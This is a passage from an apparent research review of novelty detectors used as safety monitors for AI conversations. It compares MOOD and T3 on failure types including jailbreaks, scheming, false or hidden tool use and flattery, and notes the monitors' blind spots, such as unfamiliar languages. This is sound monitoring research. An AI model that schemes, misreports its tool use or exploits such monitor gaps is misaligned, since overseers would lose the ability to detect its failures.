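|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Manipulative advice | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| **Average** | **31.3** | **47.0** | **51.8** |

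The single guard was clearly better on scheming and hidden use of tools, but similar or worse on most other failures. The team concludes that variety helps only with some failures and that developers should not rely on it alone. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because each of the six guards could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, compared with 1% for the single guard.

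Training on the six extra types also raised average recall to 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both novelty detectors, and it did better for all six base models in the study. Part of this improvement comes from similarities between the failures, especially the two kinds of deception about tools. The added data also seem to have contained only failures, so a guard could have learned to flag any conversation that used tools. The 1% threshold would not have revealed this if the familiar safe conversations contained no tools. Harmless conversations about code and tools would be a useful control for both approaches.

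### False alarms in Swahili

MOOD includes one control for harmless novelty, a set of 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. These flags were false alarms, even though the conversations were unlike the detector's training data.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance. The false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. So few examples can have a large effect because they increase the variance in the direction where they differ from the other data. For example, if the detector starts with 40,000 safe conversations whose variance in one direction is 1, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction, adding 20 of them raises the variance by about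 $100^2 \times 20/40{,}000 = 5$, to 6. Their distance then falls from 100 to $100/\sqrt{6} \approx 41$.

This fix is easy, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Stretching the covariance also makes harmful conversations in the same direction look less unusual. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show how many a corrected detector would miss, or whether the guard has a clean record in Swahili because it judges conversations well or because it can't recognize harm in that language.

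The effect on a monitor's usefulness depends on the traffic. Imagine 100,000 conversations, of which 97,900 are familiar and harmless, 2,000 are harmless but in a language new to the monitor, and 100 are failures of the excluded types in equal numbers. The recall and false alarm rates for Gemma 2 9B would give these results:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, new language | Share of alarms that are real |
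|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31 | 979 | 0 | 3.1% |
| + Mahalanobis | 38 | 979 | 1,968 | 1.3% |
| + Mahalanobis, with 20 examples | 38 | 979 | 152 | 3.3% |
| + model's stated certainty | 34 | 979 | 22 | 3.3% |

The detector catches the same seven additional failures before and after the fix, but the fix reduces the additional false alarms from 1,968 to 152. The last row uses another method from the study, in which a language model rates how certain it is that a conversation meets a set of written rules. This method flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations and raised the published average to 41.2%. On the other five base models, it changed the average by between −1.0 and +2.9 points.

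### Modelling safe prompts only

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further and use no harmful training examples. On a poster about the work, they phrase the test as "Does this still look like typical safe usage?" Their method, T3, reportedly works across 14 languages with few false alarms, which seems to conflict with the Swahili result.

T3 embeds each prompt with three general-purpose encoders. Around each safe reference prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to contain that prompt's $k$ nearest safe neighbours. Two statistics measure whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested. Two more statistics measure whether this ball contains any safe reference prompts, and what share of them it contains. T3 then learns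 which combinations of these statistics are normal for safe prompts and flags prompts with other combinations.

In a test on offensive social media posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts with the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The guard models and commercial services flagged between 52% and 100%. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the better version of T3 had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages.

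But the multilingual test included no harmless prompts from the same language sets. The harmful prompts came from two multilingual benchmarks and the safe ones from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant. A detector that flagged every prompt in Hindi, harmless or not, could have done well on the Hindi part of the test. The AUC was just as high for English, so language can't be the whole explanation. T3 may have been detecting harm, or it may have been detecting a difference in the prompts' source, as the probes in the previous section did.

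Two of the four statistics also depend on which prompts are tested together. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, the safe reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $k$ is 1. A new prompt is at 2.4. If the other prompts in the batch are at 2.3 and 2.5, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.1 and contains no safe prompts, so the new prompt looks atypical. If the others are at 0.6 and 4.5, the radius is 1.8 and the ball contains four of the six safe prompts, so the same prompt looks less atypical. A batch with many harmful prompts from one benchmark is likely to resemble the first case, whereas a single user's prompt does not come with a batch of similar prompts.

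In the paper's ablation, removing the two batch statistics raised the false positive rate on one of the multilingual benchmarks from 1.1% to 34.9%. On three other benchmarks, the rate without them was between 21% and 33%.

T3 could still handle harmless prompts in new languages better than MOOD's detector, because some of its encoders are multilingual and may place translations close together. MOOD measured distance in the activations of a guard trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. A fair comparison would test both methods on harmless prompts, one language at a time.

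T3 was much weaker where harmful prompts resembled safe ones. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it had to flag 45–54% of safe prompts on JailbreakBench and 81–88% on XSTest. It did no better than chance at separating preferred from rejected answers in a dataset where the two often differed by only a few words. The preferred answers also contained a lot of toxic text. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on carefully chosen safe examples.

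The researchers also tested T3 on 46 jailbreaks disguised as study questions, which it detected with an AUC of 0.98. They suggest that the harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the text. But the safe prompts in the test were ordinary instructions rather than harmless study questions in the same style.

Mahalanobis distance, the more effective of MOOD's two main detectors, did badly in this paper. Its AUC on AdvBench was only 0.27, meaning that in 73% of pairs the harmful request was closer to the centre of the safe data than the harmless one. Plainly worded harmful requests can be more typical than many harmless prompts, and a novelty score would then rank those harmless prompts as riskier.

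### Do these detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks could barely detect dogs as new. They think such failures are built into the approach, because neither feature distances nor uncertainty scores show whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distances show whether the input produces unusual features, and uncertainty scores show whether the model's choice of label is uncertain.

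Experiments with image models show two separate problems. Sometimes the features lack the necessary information. Even a classifier trained on features from both familiar and new images could not fully separate the two, so no distance measure on those features could either. In other cases, the features contain the information, but irrelevant features obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the new data, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

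Larger models reduced both problems slowly. A very large image model trained on internet-scale data still had more than 5% error that no feature-based method could remove. Uncertainty scores also failed on language. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was so confident on two other datasets that an uncertainty score classified more than 92% of their examples as familiar.

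Could a better model of the familiar data solve this? Li and colleagues show why it might not with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0, new data follow one centred on 2, and both have variance 1. The probability of a value $x$ under the new source, relative to the familiar one, is

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} = e^{2x-2}.$$

Suppose the two sources are equally common. At $x = 1.5$ this ratio is about 2.7, so the value is more likely to be new. At $x = -2.5$ it is about 0.001, so the value is almost certainly familiar. But −2.5 is much rarer than 1.5 in the familiar data, so even a perfect model of that data would flag −2.5 first. To do better, a detector needs some information about what the new data look like.

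The gap between novelty and failure that Guérin and colleagues described also affects safety monitors, and the Swahili conversations are the clearest example. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to handle a changed input correctly rather than flag it. They also found that training an image model to be uncertain about outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 points.

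Neither paper on language models cites this objection, but each offers a possible reply. MOOD uses novelty as extra evidence alongside a guard, so the detector can be useful without being right about every input. Its recall figures support this, although they leave out most of the problems caused by flagging harmless novel inputs. T3 uses encoders trained on broad collections of text, which should preserve distinctions that a narrow classifier would discard. This answers the cats-and-dogs example better than the problem of irrelevant features, because a general-purpose embedding also reflects topic, language and format.

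A third reply is to measure novelty in something more closely related to safety. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to a model's refusal signal, rather than its raw activations, across several layers and token positions. This should reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but it would probably miss failures that leave the refusal signal unchanged, such as a false report that a playlist exists.
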